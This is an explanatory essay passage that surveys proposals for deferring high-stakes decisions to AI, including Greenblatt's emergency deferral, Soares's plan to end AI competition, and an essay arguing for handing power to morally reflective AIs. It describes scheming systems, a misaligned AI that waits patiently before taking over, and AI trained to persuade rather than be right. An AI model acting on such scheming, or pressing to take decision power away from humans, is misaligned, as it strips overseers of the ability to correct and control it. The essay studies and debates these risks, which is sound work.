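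The discussion also mostly makes the large assumption that developers have separately dealt with scheming, sabotaged training data, hijacked systems, and systems that behave differently when they notice they are being tested. For a careful developer with months to spare, Greenblatt thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. For developers who continue as they do now, he thinks somewhat more of it comes from systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough. The 90 per cent figure therefore mostly leaves out the danger he would worry about most in a well-run project.

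He has other doubts. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how it works or how hard it is to reach. Keeping successors inside it might take ten times as much research as making them more capable, which could use up any lead. The AI systems might also do the equivalent of thirty years' work on a confusing philosophical problem and make much less progress than people would. And company leaders might ignore a system that advised them to slow down.

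The best experts disagree about strategy, and Greenblatt suggests having the systems combine several ways of reasoning. A reader objects that each expert tends to act on their own view instead, and that systems modelled on these experts may do the same. Greenblatt accepts that this is a fair concern.

His proposal is mainly for emergencies. If there were more time, he would much rather spend it on safety work, and he considers deferring to AI in a rush hugely risky. A council with a stable water supply and no dangerous rivals would have little reason to take that risk.

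### Ending the danger first

Nate Soares of MIRI separates preventing a catastrophe from choosing the long-run future. He thinks a small group may one day have to use advanced AI to stop anyone from destroying the world with it, because no competent worldwide body exists to do so. Once the emergency is over, he thinks the group should leave decisions about the long-run future to a process that allows for moral growth, rather than make them itself. His reason is that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals in place for all time, and the same would be true of any society today.

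Soares's plan offers a middle way, contrary to the claim that none exists. The AI system would have the limited task of ending the competition that makes limits such a disadvantage. It would have to do this reliably, but it wouldn't need to know what an ideal civilisation looks like. Soares is still pessimistic, because he thinks researchers don't yet know how to point advanced AI at any chosen goal. He considers failure at this stage by far the most likely outcome, but is fairly hopeful about what would follow if people got past it.

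A group strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project might be strong enough to stay in power. Carlsmith calls some ways of stabilising the world, such as extensive top-down control, "quite scary in their own right". Soares replies that people competent enough to succeed would probably also see why they should leave the future open, and that the serious alignment researchers he knows of already want to leave it open. That is only mildly reassuring, since someone else might control the system by then, and good intentions often weaken once people hold power.

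The next stage could be what the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then take as long as it needed to work out what is worth pursuing. It would take irreversible steps, such as settling distant galaxies, only after that. Humanity could still use AI to cure diseases and end poverty in the meantime, so the delay need not harm people alive today as much as a complete pause in AI would.

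However, everyone would have to hold back from the irreversible steps. An AI system could keep people safe while they learn, but if others were seizing resources in the meantime, those people might be left with nothing unless the system also competed for resources on their behalf. It would then have to give the resources back later, and people would again have to worry that it might not. The alternative is an agreement strong enough to restrain everybody, which could itself become a form of lock-in.

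Keeping the future open also leaves terrible outcomes possible. Someone whose main concern is preventing suffering might not want later generations to be free to create it on a vast scale. If people still disagreed after long reflection, they would need some way to share resources or settle the dispute.

The region could apply the same idea on a smaller scale. During a severe drought, the council could give an AI manager emergency powers over pumping and rationing for two years, but forbid it to flood valleys, sell water rights or change how the region elects its council. Residents would make those choices after the drought.

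### Handing decisions to reflective AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay that Forethought published in June, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including many of the lasting ones that Greenblatt would leave to people. It favours systems that examine moral arguments carefully and sometimes change their values as a result. Such systems could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

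The essay accepts something close to value fragility and uses it to argue against human control. If most of the possible value depends on answering hard moral questions correctly, people will probably miss most of it too, because they seldom study such questions and often ignore the answers. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future built on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that without a handoff, nobody will steer the future by moral reasoning, and guesses that such a future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise future.

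Much of the argument depends on these guesses. If each ratio were exactly a tenth, a handoff with a 10 per cent chance of the compromise future and a 90 per cent chance of a worthless one would be as good on average as leaving people in charge. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous human future has half the attainable value would find that gamble reckless.

The essay sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

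- alignment: strong evidence that the systems have no hidden scheming motives, either from consistently good behaviour when they could misbehave or from study of their internal workings;
- philosophical aptitude: a real interest in finding moral truth, and a willingness to hold unpopular views and revise them;
- no lock-in: no wish to fix their current values in place without very good reason;
- coherence: stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current systems lack;
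- intelligence: enough ability for the decisions they receive, and an immense advantage over people before they take most of them;
- testing: success in lower-stakes work such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

Because of the first condition, the essay largely agrees that alignment should come before a handoff, unless the alternative is worse. It disagrees with the premise that nobody can find out beforehand whether AI is aligned. One of its arguments is that a misaligned superintelligent AI capable of taking over would eventually do so, so people still alive after several centuries would know it was safe. But a patient misaligned system that expected people to hand over power voluntarily would have a good reason to wait.

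Philosophical aptitude may be even harder to verify. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. But philosophers disagree about most of the important questions, and an AI system trained to impress them might learn to be persuasive instead of right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise tasks like this.

### Legitimacy and lock-in

A handoff might be illegitimate even if the AI systems governed well, just as a benevolent dictatorship would be. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, and that letting only humans hold power would exclude them. One way to hand over power would be to give such minds political rights. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use more distant resources. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that democratic participation has much value apart from the decisions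 it produces, and compares the handoff to electing representatives.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because voters can dismiss their representatives, and a permanent handoff would remove that power. The point about digital minds is more serious, because a government that ignored them could do enormous harm if they can suffer. But most of them don't exist yet, and whoever holds power will influence which ones do. Their possible interests are a strong reason to be careful about creating them, but less clearly a reason to give up power in advance.

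Another question in the essay is why people should have the last word if AI has better judgement, since letting an amateur veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make him play worse. But in chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Residents who veto a plan to flood their valley may fully understand its effects and simply care more about the valley.

The essay responds to the lock-in objection by arguing that leaving power with people is also risky, because people have locked in harmful institutions for long periods. It adds that power in human hands is probably no easier to transfer than power in AI hands. It recommends training AI systems to worry about lock-in and, if the handoff comes early, creating a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention.

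But keeping control does seem easier to reverse than handing it over. A human government that keeps control this year can usually still hand it over next year. An AI government would give it back only if it chose to or if people could still force it to, and a legal right to resume control would be little use to people who had forgotten how to govern. The essay is right that human rulers can also close off options, so the advantage of waiting depends on keeping them in check.

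Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading companies' AI systems to agree on a plan, to prevent a company or government from building an AI ruler that serves only its own interests. This would make it harder for one company to favour itself, but it would help less against a mistake that all the systems had learned from similar training data.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to trust AI systems too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits. It also expects them to hand over decisions too late, keeping people in the loop long after human involvement has become mostly a source of delay. For a while, AI systems might control their own data centres and be able to take over if they tried, while people were still too slow to let them solve urgent problems.

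The group isn't confident about this prediction. A principal who trusts a system doesn't have to let it decide, so a delay that looks harmful could be sensible caution.

Greenblatt also worries that companies may put off preparing to defer to AI while they keep making their systems more capable, because deferring sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model. They would hand over control later, to systems that were harder to align. He would weigh the benefit of more human preparation against the benefit of giving the AI systems more time before an outside danger arrived. If time had nearly run out, he thinks it could make sense to defer even to systems that were probably scheming. Opponents fear that calling this a reasonable last resort will make people more willing to do it while they still have other choices.

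The region's council could easily delegate some powers too early and others too late. To save money, it might remove the manual controls and let the manager's software run every dam gate, while still requiring a councillor to sign each night's pump schedule. This would expose residents to sabotage and make management hardly any faster. The council would do better to keep the manual controls and the people who can use them, and let the manager set the pump schedules without a signature.
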